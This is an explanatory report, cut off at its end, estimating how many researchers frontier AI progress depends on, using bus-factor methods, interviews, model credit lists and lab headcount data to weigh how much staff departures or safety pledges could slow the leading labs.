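# How many people work on frontier AI capabilities, and how concentrated they are in a few labs

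## Who counts as a frontier capability researcher, and what a bus number is

Frontier AI development means building AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. A small number of companies do it, and researchers and engineers at each use large amounts of computing power to produce new models. Estimates of how many people this progress depends on range from about a hundred to tens of thousands. The number matters for judging how easily a lab could lose its lead by losing staff, and whether researchers who worry about the safety of their work could slow it by collectively refusing to do it. Some of the disagreement is about facts that the companies do not publish, but much of it arises because people count different staff and ask different questions about them.

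### Labs and jobs

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. A firm that builds products on another company's model is not a frontier lab. In late 2026, people who use the term nearly always mean OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they usually add Meta and xAI. Whether Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu belong on the list depends on how close to the highest capability a lab must be. Their best models trail the American leaders on most general comparisons, but the gap is small enough that anyone counting the people who could keep advancing the frontier should disclose leaving them out.

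Capability work is research and engineering meant to make the next model more able. It starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of material. Pretraining researchers choose the network's design and size, run small experiments to forecast how a large run will turn out, and then monitor the large run. In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, the model attempts tasks, an automatic check or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers at this stage put much of their effort into the tasks and the scoring, because a badly designed score rewards the model for earning points without doing the task.

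Both stages need data. Data teams gather and filter text, remove duplicates, commission material from experts and generate artificial examples with existing models. Infrastructure engineers write the software that lets thousands of chips work as one machine and recovers a training run when some chips fail. Evaluation staff build and run the tests that show whether a change helped.

Safety researchers instead study whether a model behaves as its makers intend and how to prevent harm when it does not. Product, sales and support staff bring finished models to customers. "Technical staff" covers researchers and engineers of all kinds at a lab, including those who work on safety or on the app, so a count of technical staff will overstate the number doing capability work. Job titles are little help, since several labs call nearly all of these people "member of technical staff".

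Some jobs are hard to classify. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using scores based on people's judgements of its answers, came largely out of safety research and became a standard way of making models useful. An engineer who makes models run faster for customers also speeds up reinforcement learning, which requires the model to produce huge numbers of attempts. Someone who tests for dangerous abilities may write a test that a capability team later uses as a training target. Contractors who write training tasks and academics who publish methods that the labs adopt also contribute, though they aren't on a lab's payroll. A strict count excludes all of these people, and a broad one can be several times larger because of the difference in definition alone.

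### The bus number

The idea of a bus number comes from software engineering, where it means the smallest number of developers a bus would have to hit before a project stalls. *Bus Factor In Practice* (Jabrayilzade, Tüzün and colleagues, 2022) credits this definition to Coplien, a writer on software development. The number is also called the "bus factor", "truck factor" or "lottery factor". An early example is the programming language Python, which in 1994 depended heavily on its creator, Guido van Rossum. In *If Guido was hit by a bus?*, McLay (1994) told Python's mailing list that this dependence had been the main objection to the language at a meeting he had just attended. He suspected that somebody else would probably take over, but managers choosing a technology wanted to know. For AI labs, a slightly wider definition is more useful: the smallest number of people whose loss, whether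 by accident or resignation, would stop a project or slow it by a stated amount.

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, found a way to get a number out of this. They took 133 popular open-source projects, whose code and history of changes anyone can read on the website GitHub. Their program lists a project's source files, merges the different names that one developer may have used, and traces who changed each file. It then credits every file to its authors, meaning the people who could maintain it from now on, whether or not they created it. A formula called degree of authorship (DOA) does the crediting:

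DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 for the developer who created the file and 0 for everyone else, DL is the number of changes the developer being scored made to it, and AC is the number other people made. A developer counts as an author if their score is at least 3.293 and exceeds 75% of the highest score on that file. Suppose one developer created a file and changed it ten times, another changed it twenty times, and a third changed it once. Their scores are about 5.0, 5.8 and 2.4, so only the first two count as authors.

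The program then removes the developer with the most files, checks how many files still have an author, and repeats. It stops when more than half of the files have no author. The truck factor is the number of developers removed by then.

Files are not essential to the method, which works on any project that divides into parts. Take an imaginary lab with six researchers and five areas of work:

| Area | Who knows it | Who is left if A, B and F go |
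|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A, B | nobody |
| Reinforcement learning | B | nobody |
| Data | C, D | C, D |
| Infrastructure | B, E | E |
| Evaluation | F | nobody |

The bus number is 3, because losing A, B and F leaves three of the five areas uncovered, which is more than half, and no two departures leave more than two uncovered. Two other trios would also leave three uncovered (A, B and E, or B, E and F), and all three trios include B.

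Removing the top people one by one can miss this answer. B goes first, with three areas. The other five researchers then tie at one area each, and Avelino and colleagues' program breaks ties by taking the first name it finds. If the names are in alphabetical order, it removes A, then C, whose departure leaves no area uncovered because D also knows data, and then D, for a count of 4. Piccolo (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Heuristics for Bus-Factor Estimation*, tested this shortcut on more than a thousand artificial networks of people and tasks and found that it can badly inflate the estimate. Large projects need some shortcut because finding the true minimum is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case.

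Most of the 133 projects depended on very few people. Avelino and colleagues found a truck factor of 1 for 45 of them and 2 for another 42, while the Linux kernel had the highest, at 57. Thousands of outside developers had contributed small installation recipes to Homebrew, a tool that installs other software on Apple computers. Its truck factor was 250 with those recipes included and 2 without them. A count of AI researchers could be distorted in the same way if it mixes people who could keep the core of a project going with people who once made a useful addition.

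Avelino and colleagues also asked developers whether their project would be in trouble if the people counted in its truck factor left, and got usable responses for 62 projects. Developers of 24 projects agreed, those of 6 partly agreed, and those of 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought others could take over. Two projects had already lost their single key author and carried on, though one went through a period when problems went unfixed for a long time. So a low truck factor is good evidence that knowledge is concentrated in a few people, but much weaker evidence that the project would fail without them.

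Records of code changes also leave out what people know from reviewing colleagues' work and talking to them. Jabrayilzade and colleagues give the example of a senior engineer who hardly writes code but may still understand the project best. When they added reviews and meetings to the calculation for 13 projects at the software company JetBrains, their estimates agreed slightly better with those of the engineers who worked there. The omission may matter more at a research lab, which probably keeps more of its knowledge outside the code than a software company does, in judgements about which experiment to run and why the last one failed.

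AI systems that write code also make it harder to tell who understands it. In *The Substrate Collapse*, Wheeler (2026) argues that authorship used to be a fair sign of understanding because people had to think about code to write it, but that it no longer is when a person merely approves what a machine produced. His essay has no new data, and his conclusion that every measure built on authorship is now invalid is stronger than the evidence he cites. Still, where machines write much of the code, a change log no longer shows who could repair it.

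Counting uncovered areas also misses people who mainly connect the work of others. *The Theory and Practice of Computing the Bus-Factor* (Piccolo, De Meo and colleagues, 2026) describes a project of nine people and four tasks, in which one person works on all four tasks and each task has two other people. The uncovered-task rule gives a bus number of 7. But the project splits into four separate pieces once the connecting person leaves, and a measure that tracks how many tasks remain linked gives about 2. Someone who connects the work of the pretraining, data and reinforcement learning teams could be such a person, and the five-area table would not show it.

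### Coelho's question

In spring 2026 Terence Coelho asked a version of the bus number question on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who follow AI closely. He wanted to know, to a rough order of magnitude, how many technical researchers would have to leave to cause a twofold slowdown in frontier capabilities over the next year. He later specified that whoever chooses these people knows the history of every researcher at the top labs and picks those whose loss would slow progress most, and that the labs may hire replacements immediately.

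Coelho asks what would slow a project, whereas the truck factor measures how many departures would stop it, and the answers can differ widely. *Principles of Antifragile Software* (2014) treats a slowdown as the normal result when a developer leaves, lasting until the rest of the team has learned what that person knew, and treats the failure of the whole project as rare. But an earlier study quoted by Jabrayilzade and colleagues found that 16% of 1,932 open-source projects had lost all their key engineers, and that other people continued the work in only 41% of those cases. Some of the rest may have reached the end of their useful life, however, and volunteer projects, unlike frontier labs, can't offer replacements a salary.

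How long a replacement takes to become useful may therefore matter more than how many people leave. Suppose that all progress in the six-person lab halts when F leaves, because nobody else can tell which experiments worked. If a new hire needs six months to learn evaluation, the lab makes half a year's progress in a year, so one departure meets Coelho's condition. If the new hire needs one month, the lab loses about 8% of the year's progress. The table doesn't show which case is more realistic, because it lists who knows an area today but not how fast anyone else could learn it.

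*A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) defines the bus factor as the fewest developers who account for half of a project's commits (saved changes to its code). After merging duplicate identities, it finds a bus factor of 1 for 96% of 189.9 million projects. That total includes projects with only one developer, so the result is weak evidence about large teams. The definition resembles Coelho's halving, but losing the people who produced half of past output would halve the future pace only if nobody replaced them and their colleagues carried on exactly as before.

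The effect of departures depends on who leaves as well as how many. In the six-person lab, three well-chosen departures would leave three areas with nobody to cover them, but three random departures would do so only 15% of the time. If people left in random order, it would take 4.35 departures on average. The gap can be far wider in a large organisation with a few heavily connected people. Piccolo and colleagues cite research on such networks, which withstand random losses well but break quickly when they lose their best-connected members. Coelho was aware of the difference. When a commenter estimated the effect of a typical researcher, Coelho replied that this was a surprising answer to a more practical question than the one he had meant to ask. The effect of a real walkout would probably be somewhere between the random and well-chosen cases, since the people willing to join would be neither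 randomly drawn nor selected by an expert.

The bus number for one lab also differs from the bus number for the frontier. If the leading lab stopped completely and its nearest rival were three months behind and moving at the same speed, the rival would reach the old frontier after three months and push it forward for the remaining nine. The year's progress would fall by a quarter. If three labs each looked like the six-person example and knew nothing of one another's work, stalling all of them would take nine departures instead of three. Coelho's wording covers the top labs together but doesn't specify whether people who quit one lab may join another. If they may, competitors gain some of what the first lab loses, and even more people would have to leave.

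## Four views of how many people matter

People who estimate how many departures would slow frontier AI usually start from a belief about what drives progress. Some believe a core of perhaps a hundred researchers is responsible for it. Others think the work takes thousands of people, that computing power and AI systems matter more than staff, or that a few executives and chief scientists make the decisions that matter. These beliefs lead to different answers about who would have to join a safety commitment for it to have any effect.

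### A small core

In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade argues that the people who build AI have more power over it than their chief executives do. Thousands of people could do most jobs at an ordinary technology company, but few have the skills an AI lab needs. Its staff must manage clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, know the hardware in detail and have a feel for the mathematics, often after a doctorate. Losing them could therefore destroy a lab, and employees who act together can insist on changes to how it tests models or which research it funds.

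The essay's number comes from an unnamed technologist, who once told the investor that "maybe 100 people" in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The investor, writing in early 2025, doesn't say when the technologist said this, but adds that the number has since grown.

People who hire AI researchers have made similar guesses. Naveen Rao, then vice president of AI at the software company Databricks, told The Verge that finding a top researcher was like looking for LeBron James (*The AI talent wars are just getting started*, 2024). He agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a new frontier model. The Ringer also compared AI recruiting to basketball in summer 2025, when Meta was recruiting OpenAI's staff. Eight people gave Reuters estimates of the number of elite researchers, ranging from a few dozen to around a thousand (Gulf Times,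 2025).

David Luan, who then ran Amazon's lab for artificial general intelligence (AGI), gave a more careful estimate in August 2025, in the interview *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*. He said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget to train a frontier model, and that about 500 others would be extremely valuable on a project that already had enough people from the first group. He explained that in most software, one engineer can build the save feature while another works on cloud storage. A frontier lab produces a single model, so choices about pretraining, reinforcement learning and making the model run fast all affect one another, sometimes unpredictably. For this reason, Luan prefers ten of the best people to a hundred average ones. If he is right, the people who understand these interactions resemble the one person who connected all four tasks in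 Piccolo and colleagues' nine-person example.

All of these figures are guesses by people who recruit or invest. Luan advised job-seekers that tiny teams with lots of computing power are the right recipe, which was also how he described his own lab. But companies have backed the belief with money. Reuters' sources said that top OpenAI researchers regularly received more than $10 million a year and that Google DeepMind had offered $20 million. Those packages were roughly 18 and 37 times the average of about $542,000 in salary and shares for top engineers at large technology companies. Both multiples are far below the "10,000x" engineers and researchers that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, marvelled at in a 2023 post.

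A core of 150 people would make a safety commitment easier to organise, since most of them could probably talk to one another directly. It would also give labs a strong reason to win them over with money. When some top OpenAI researchers showed interest in joining the start-up Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI offered them $2 million bonuses and at least $20 million in extra equity to stay. Some had to stay only a year to collect the whole bonus.

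A harder problem for such a pledge is that a few core researchers who refused to sign could train successors. Luan said that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier, and that newcomers make a difference very quickly if they work with a couple of people who have learned from past training runs. The pledge would therefore need nearly all of the core to sign, and even then it might cause a delay of only a few years.

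### Thousands of people

Altman has argued that the pool of capable researchers is large. In August 2025, he told CNBC that the enormous pay offers were a bet that a "medium-sized handful of people" would find the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He guessed that many thousands of people, and probably tens or hundreds of thousands, could do this work (Ma, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*, 2025). He had a reason to play down the importance of top researchers, because Meta was trying to hire OpenAI's.

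The credits for recent models give this view something firmer than a guess. Aaron Scher and other researchers counted them for *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty whose enforcers would need to know whom to watch. They found 470 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 to Google's Gemini 1.5 and 559 to Meta's Llama 3. Three Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, had 199, 177 and 168. The total is 2,708. Anthropic and xAI don't publish enough detail to count, and other companies may also have able staff, so the researchers settled on about 5,000. They then listed wider and narrower groups:

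| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Luan's guess of fewer than 150 |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | 2,708 credited contributors, plus an allowance for other companies |
| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 | No calculation given |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | About 1 million | 896,000 employees at ten companies |
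| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Users of AI software sites, students on a popular course |

The figure of 5,000 is less reliable than it looks. Nearly half of it is the allowance for people who aren't on any of the six lists. The Gemini 1.5 list supplies 42% of the names, and companies decide whom to credit. The lists may include safety researchers, people who have left and people who have worked on two of the models. The estimate of a core in the hundreds cites only Luan's interview, so it isn't independent evidence of a small core.

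A later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), puts the relevant population at thousands or tens of thousands, and calls tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. It gives no further calculation. The figure falls between the 5,000 technical staff and the 70,000 conference attendees.

A high estimate makes sense for Scher because he wants to know whose activities governments would have to monitor if they banned frontier research, and that includes academics and former employees who could take it up in secret. More people could do the work than are doing it now, and they may far outnumber the people whose departure would slow it. Scher also calls the skills rare, so he and Luan could both be right.

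If the frontier really needs thousands of people, a hundred resignations would barely slow it, and each researcher would have little reason to quit unless many others did too. A conditional pledge, which binds its signers only once a stated number have signed, could remove the fear of acting alone, but that number would have to be in the thousands. A mass pledge could also easily miss a small group. Scher and his co-authors warn in the draft treaty that a search for a completely different kind of AI might involve only a few researchers with ordinary hardware. Instead of a pledge, Scher considers making the research a crime, which he guesses would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this speculative.

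### From 25,000 employees to 100

One reader who replied to Coelho's question started from a large headcount and ended with a small core. The reply is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from a chain of guesses. Its writer disclaimed any relevant knowledge and admitted to being poorly calibrated, but the estimate is still worth examining because each guess is explicit.

The writer began with 4,500 employees at OpenAI, 2,500 at Anthropic and 6,000 at Google DeepMind. OpenAI planned to double in size by the end of the year, so the writer raised its figure to 8,000 and doubled the other two, for a total of 25,000. The top 1% would be 250 people, and losing the best 100 of them might halve the pace of progress. The writer's first range, with 75% confidence, was 25 to 1,000. After reading that about 50 top people had left OpenAI, the writer decided that this range didn't properly account for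 there being several labs, and raised the low end to 100.

The headcount is the easiest part to correct. About half of the 25,000 had not been hired yet, and new recruits are unlikely to make up half of the top 1%. Counting only the 13,000 existing employees would shrink the core, the top 1%, from 250 to 130. The writer also treated every employee as a researcher. If only a third of the 13,000 did capability work, the top 1% would be 43 people. But the estimate also leaves out Meta, xAI and every Chinese lab, and including them would raise it. The three Chinese models in the treaty researchers' count accounted for a fifth of the names.

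The choice of 1% has hardly any basis. The writer mentions that eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and then that OpenAI had roughly 1,000 employees in 2023. But the paper came from Google, and the number of people who wrote one celebrated paper is a poor guide to how many have produced the advances since.

Whether losing 100 people would halve progress depends on how unequal contributions are. Suppose that contributions add up and that nobody replaces those who leave. Then *k* people out of *N* account for half of all progress if each contributes (*N* − *k*)/*k* times as much as each of the others. With 25,000 people, that ratio is 999 for a core of 25, 249 for a core of 100, and 24 for a core of 1,000. The writer's first range therefore implies that a core researcher contributes between 24 and 999 times as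 much as each other employee.

If Altman had meant his 10,000 literally, three such people would produce more than everyone else at the three labs combined. The pay ratios of 18 and 37 would imply a core of about 650 to 1,300 people, near or above the top of the writer's range. That estimate is reliable only if pay is proportional to contribution, which it may not be, and the ratios compare stars with highly paid engineers elsewhere, not with the average lab employee.

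The evidence behind the revision is weak too. The writer thought the 50 departures had plausibly slowed OpenAI by a factor of two but gave no measurement. Even if OpenAI slowed down, people who left for rival labs may have sped those labs up.

### Compute and AI systems set the pace

Luan believes that very few people can lead the training of a frontier model, yet he left his start-up Adept, which had raised $450 million, because he expected computing power to become too expensive for it. In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, he said that anyone who wants to be at the frontier of intelligence has to be at the frontier of compute, and that each of the main research problems left before AGI would need a cluster costing at least $10 billion.

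Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) makes a similar point about famous researchers who start companies. Even with billions of dollars from investors, they need huge amounts of computing power, access to data and the ability to withstand prolonged losses, which favours companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta. Some researchers choose their employers for such resources. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, told Reuters that he joined the company because it would commit people and computing power to the work he wanted to do, although it had not made him the best financial offer.

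On this view, a lab loses less when a researcher resigns than the researcher's talent would suggest. If researchers have to wait for chips, colleagues can use the ones that person would have used and run their own experiments sooner. The lab still loses that person's ideas and judgement.

AI systems could further reduce the dependence on staff. Scher expects that they would be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty came into force, and he points out that they are trivially easy to copy. The sources he cites for a large shift within several years include Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In July 2026 The Information reported that an OpenAI researcher considered the company's GPT-5.6 better at AI research than most human interns. This is an employee's opinion of the company's own product, and a system that could replace an intern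 would still be far from able to replace one of Luan's 150 people.

Others in the industry say talent is scarcer than computing power. During the hiring contest of 2025, an investor claimed in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* that computing power had become more abundant and that talent was the new bottleneck. Expensive chips can also make researchers more valuable. On a $10 billion cluster, a change that makes training 1% more efficient is worth about $100 million, five times the largest annual package in the Reuters report. Altman told CNBC that spending on compute was one reason for the high pay.

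Each side may be right about some labs. A start-up with famous founders can be short of chips, while a large company with plenty of chips can be short of people who know how to use them. Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which suggests that Meta, at least, did not think chips were enough. Scher says that how much compute holds back frontier research "is not publicly established".

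If chips do determine how fast AI advances, a pledge by researchers to withhold their work would have a smaller effect than their share of the work suggests, and the people who buy and allocate chips would matter more. Automation would also limit how long such a pledge could be effective, because researchers can withhold only work their employer still needs from them. A pledge that took effect after AI systems could do most of that work would come too late.

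### Leaders decide

The Brookings investor disputed the common assumption that the power to shape AI lies overwhelmingly with company leaders and sometimes with their funders. But *Researchers United?* also concedes much of the case for that assumption. Training one model can cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and leaders control that money. Perhaps no employee could stop a release alone, and when people resign because they can't change a company's direction, others replace them, often with similar ideas.

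Leaders also choose which ideas get a serious trial. Hundreds of people at a lab may be able to suggest a new training method, but somebody has to pick one and commit a large share of the lab's chips to it before anyone knows whether it works. Luan warned young researchers that they would have little chance to test their ideas at a lab with 3,000 people, because so many senior colleagues were waiting to try their own.

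Some writers think very few people could end up controlling AI. Scher and his co-authors argue in the draft treaty that, as things stand, a private company will probably build superintelligence and "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control it. Altman warned in August 2026 that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). Both statements are about who would control the technology once it exists. They are weaker evidence about who could stop its development, since a chief executive may control a finished model that took a thousand people to build.

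Amazon's closure of Luan's lab shows how much executives can decide. Luan left in February 2026, and the company later closed the lab, according to The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab*. A management decision, rather than a walkout, ended that attempt to reach the frontier. It is less clear that Luan's departure caused the closure, because Amazon was cutting jobs across the company and its models had rarely been near the frontier.

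A leader who leaves may also take other people along. Mira Murati left as OpenAI's chief technology officer in September 2024, and counting that as one departure would miss most of its effect. Reuters reported that she recruited 20 OpenAI employees before announcing her own company the following February, and that the company later had about 60 staff, some from other labs.

But leaders also depend on staff. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, employees threatened to leave en masse, and he returned. The Brookings investor rightly counts this as proof of staff power, but the employees used that power to restore a chief executive.

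If leaders decide what a lab does, a safety commitment would benefit most from the signatures of a few executives and chief scientists. Their promises might last only as long as they kept their jobs or their investors' support. Employees could still make a pledge aimed at changing the leaders' minds. It would need enough signers that refusing their demands would hurt the company more than accepting them, even if they were too few to halt the work.

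### Where the views part

These views can overlap because people may be counting different groups, such as those who could do the work, those who do it now, or those who direct it. Altman has made statements that support each of the four views. Answers to several factual questions would still help in choosing between them.

One question is how many people at each lab do capability work. The treaty researchers' figure of 5,000 and the LessWrong writer's 25,000 cover different groups of staff, and neither is limited to people who do capability work. Another question is how unequal their contributions are. A pledge needs many more signers if a core researcher does 20 times as much as a colleague than if the researcher does 200 times as much.

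How quickly researchers can be replaced is also uncertain, and it made a large difference in the imaginary six-person lab. Luan's figure of three or four years is how long some newcomers took to reach the top of the field, but he also thinks junior researchers become useful much sooner when they work with experienced ones.

What happens when a lab loses researchers but keeps its chips also helps show whether compute or people was the main limit. It was compute if the remaining staff can run experiments of nearly the same quality, and people if the chips sit idle or run poor experiments. The evidence has to come from current labs rather than those of 2023, because the answer may change as AI systems take over more of the work.

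The remaining question is who gets their way when leaders and staff disagree. Altman's return doesn't settle it, because he and most of his employees wanted the same thing. A better test would be a case in which researchers refused to do work their chief executive wanted done.

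## How many people the leading labs employ on capabilities

Frontier labs seldom disclose how many of their people do capability work, so most estimates start from total headcount. Headcounts are fairly good for OpenAI and Anthropic, rougher for Google DeepMind, and scarce for the rest. To estimate capability staff from headcount, outsiders have to guess what share of employees are technical and what share of those help make the next model more capable. Reasonable guesses give between 2,000 and 9,500 capability staff across OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in autumn 2026.

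### Total staff

Anthropic's figure is the most reliable because it comes from the registration statement that a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the American public, and investors can sue over false statements in it. Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the filing, gives the same total. Headcount grew 5.6-fold in 21 months, or about 2.7-fold a year. The LessWrong writer who made the Fermi estimate had allowed for 5,000 employees, which Anthropic had passed by September.

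OpenAI's latest figure has weaker support. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) reports that the company had about 4,500 staff in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. The Financial Times got both numbers from two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter, and OpenAI did not immediately comment.

Both companies were much smaller in 2023. The Information reported late that year that Anthropic had grown from 85 people in January to 300, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, had 275, nearly as many as Anthropic, so staff numbers would have been almost no help in predicting which of those two would be at the frontier in 2026.

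Google DeepMind's staff are harder to count because it is a division of a much larger company. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a LessWrong post from autumn 2025, estimated that DeepMind had about 6,700 staff and was growing 1.4-fold a year. About half of the data points came from a single source and the rest from media reports. The post also estimated that OpenAI had 7,400 people and Anthropic 2,300, based mostly on figures from market-research firms. These firms may scrape LinkedIn profiles, survey companies and read the news, but they often don't publish their methods.

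Later reports provide a check on those two numbers. If OpenAI grew steadily between late 2023 and March 2026, it had about 3,200 employees when the post appeared, less than half the market-research figure. According to the post, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had cautioned against the higher numbers. The same calculation for Anthropic gives about 2,000, so that estimate was only slightly too high. Market-research counts can therefore be nearly right or more than twice the likely headcount, and it's hard to tell in advance which. Google DeepMind's 6,700 could have a similar error. But Google DeepMind was probably still the largest of the three in 2025, since Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* put OpenAI and Anthropic well behind it.

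Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, takes staff counts from company disclosures, statements by executives and staff, and reports in established media. It avoids market-research databases and looks for counts of full-time, permanent employees. In November 2026, its database had 51 staff counts for 11 companies, which is few for an industry that changes this quickly. Epoch AI also warns that a count may be months old when it is published. In May 2025, for example, The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that Anthropic had more than 800 employees, although the company had about 940 at the end of 2024.

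| Lab | Date | Staff | Kind of count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2016 | 52 | Everyone employed at any time that year, from a tax form | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | Whole company | The Information |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | Whole company | The Information |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | About 4,500 | Whole company, unnamed sources | Tetley |
| OpenAI | End of 2026 | About 8,000 | Plan | Tetley |
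| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | Whole company | The Information |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | Whole company | The Information |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | About 940 | Whole company, legal filing | IBTimes UK |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | 5,300 | Whole company, legal filing | IBTimes UK |
| Google DeepMind | Autumn 2025 | About 6,700 | Division, third-party estimates | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |
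| Meta's AI division, xAI, DeepSeek | Autumn 2025 | Fewer than 2,300 each | Upper limit only | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |

The last row is an upper limit because the post had too little data to estimate a trend for these labs and stated only that each had fewer employees than Anthropic. The row also predates much of the expansion of 2026. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, isn't in Epoch's database for lack of data. For the Chinese labs, the best public numbers are still the credits that the draft treaty counted, which name fewer than 200 people for each model.

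Even accurate totals would not be directly comparable between labs. Epoch AI's *AI companies* uses Google DeepMind to represent all of Google's AI effort. Many OpenAI employees work in support jobs that Google staffs outside DeepMind, so a DeepMind employee is more likely to be a researcher or engineer. But some people who work on AI at Google are also outside DeepMind. Labs also differ in what they outsource. A lab that employs the people who write and grade its training data will look larger than one that pays a contractor for the same work.

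### What the other employees do

Job postings are the best public evidence about the mix of jobs at the leading labs. For *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) collected the labs' open roles in early March and sorted them by function. The largest category at OpenAI and Anthropic was "go-to-market", meaning sales and related work.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
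|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| of which helping customers adopt AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | not given | 12% | not given | 7% |

OpenAI had 21 openings for its effort to design its own chips. These made up 3% of its listings, so it must have been advertising about 700 roles in total. Roughly 200 were in sales and 50 in research. Another 15 were for a consumer device and seven for robotics, which, with the chip roles, brings hardware to 43, nearly as many as research.

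Denain and Hutcheson point out that these shares can't simply be applied to current staff. A team with 20 openings might be large and growing or might not exist yet, and a single advertisement for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none. The advertised mix of roles is probably also more commercial than the existing one. A company that hired mainly researchers in its early years and then moved into sales would have many more researchers than its advertisements suggest.

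Labs may also fill research jobs without advertising them. Lindsay, in *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, found only seven research postings at OpenAI for ten named research teams. She suggests that the teams were full, that OpenAI was recruiting privately, or that it had moved from research to shipping products. She favours the last explanation because the company also had 31 openings for product engineers. Private recruitment seems at least as likely for senior people, since labs court well-known researchers directly, and job postings would then understate the size of research.

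The word "research" also leaves out some capability work. Anthropic was hiring for a team that builds the environments in which models practise tasks during reinforcement learning, and for another that builds realistic settings for long tasks. People in those jobs help make the next model more capable whether they are called researchers or engineers, as do the engineers who keep large training runs going. So the 7% and 12% are better read as rough lower limits on capability hiring.

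But many people with the title "engineer" do no capability work. Labs now place "forward deployed engineers" with customers to build systems around a finished model. A Barron's analysis carried by Mint counted 800 of them at Anthropic and OpenAI combined, most of them hired within the previous year. That is about 7% or 8% of the two companies' staff, and perhaps a tenth of their technical staff. Anthropic was already pursuing this strategy in September 2025, when it said it would expand its applied AI team fivefold that year and triple its workforce outside the United States, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* reported that OpenAI's plan for 8,000 employees included specialists in "technical ambassadorship", who help companies use its tools.

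Much of the growth in headcount since 2024 has therefore probably been outside capability work, so Anthropic's 5.6-fold expansion does not mean that 5.6 times as many people now train its models.

### Credits, LinkedIn and payroll

The list of people credited for a model reflects capability work more closely than total headcount does, and it allows a rough estimate of the share of a company involved. The draft treaty counts 470 names for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Assuming steady growth, OpenAI had about 2,800 employees then, so the list covers about 17% of the company. For Gemini 1.5, released in early 2024, the treaty counts 1,135 names. Projecting Google DeepMind's growth backwards gives just under 4,000 staff at the time, so the list equals between a quarter and a third of the division.

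Part of the difference may be because some companies give credit more generously than others. Google may also have credited people outside DeepMind, and the estimate of DeepMind's staff could be well off. Each author list covers only one model, so it can miss people who were already working on the next one. Author lists also can't fill the largest gap in the Chinese figures, because a company such as Alibaba employs many people on AI who never appear as authors.

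Counts based on LinkedIn can be too high or too low. The labs' job titles are uninformative, some people have no profile or still list an old employer, and contractors may list the lab they work for as if it employed them. A careful researcher could reduce these errors by reading individual profiles and matching them to papers, though people who work on a lab's most secret projects have good reason to describe their jobs vaguely.

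Payroll is also a poor proxy for headcount. Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly six times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Its headcount grew only about 2.7-fold over a typical year in this period. Most of the added cost was stock-based pay, so an estimate based on spending would have greatly overstated staff growth.

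A company's own figure for the size of its research group would be the simplest evidence, if the company specified which jobs it counted. A lab trying to recruit researchers might define research broadly, and one trying to impress investors with its efficiency might prefer a small number. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reported that Anthropic made its revenue per employee part of its pitch to investors and told them that its average engineer was contributing 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If AI systems write most of that code, even a perfect count of engineers would be a weaker guide to a lab's output than it used to be.

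### An estimate in three factors

The number of capability staff can be written as a product:

capability staff = headcount × technical share × share of technical staff on capability work

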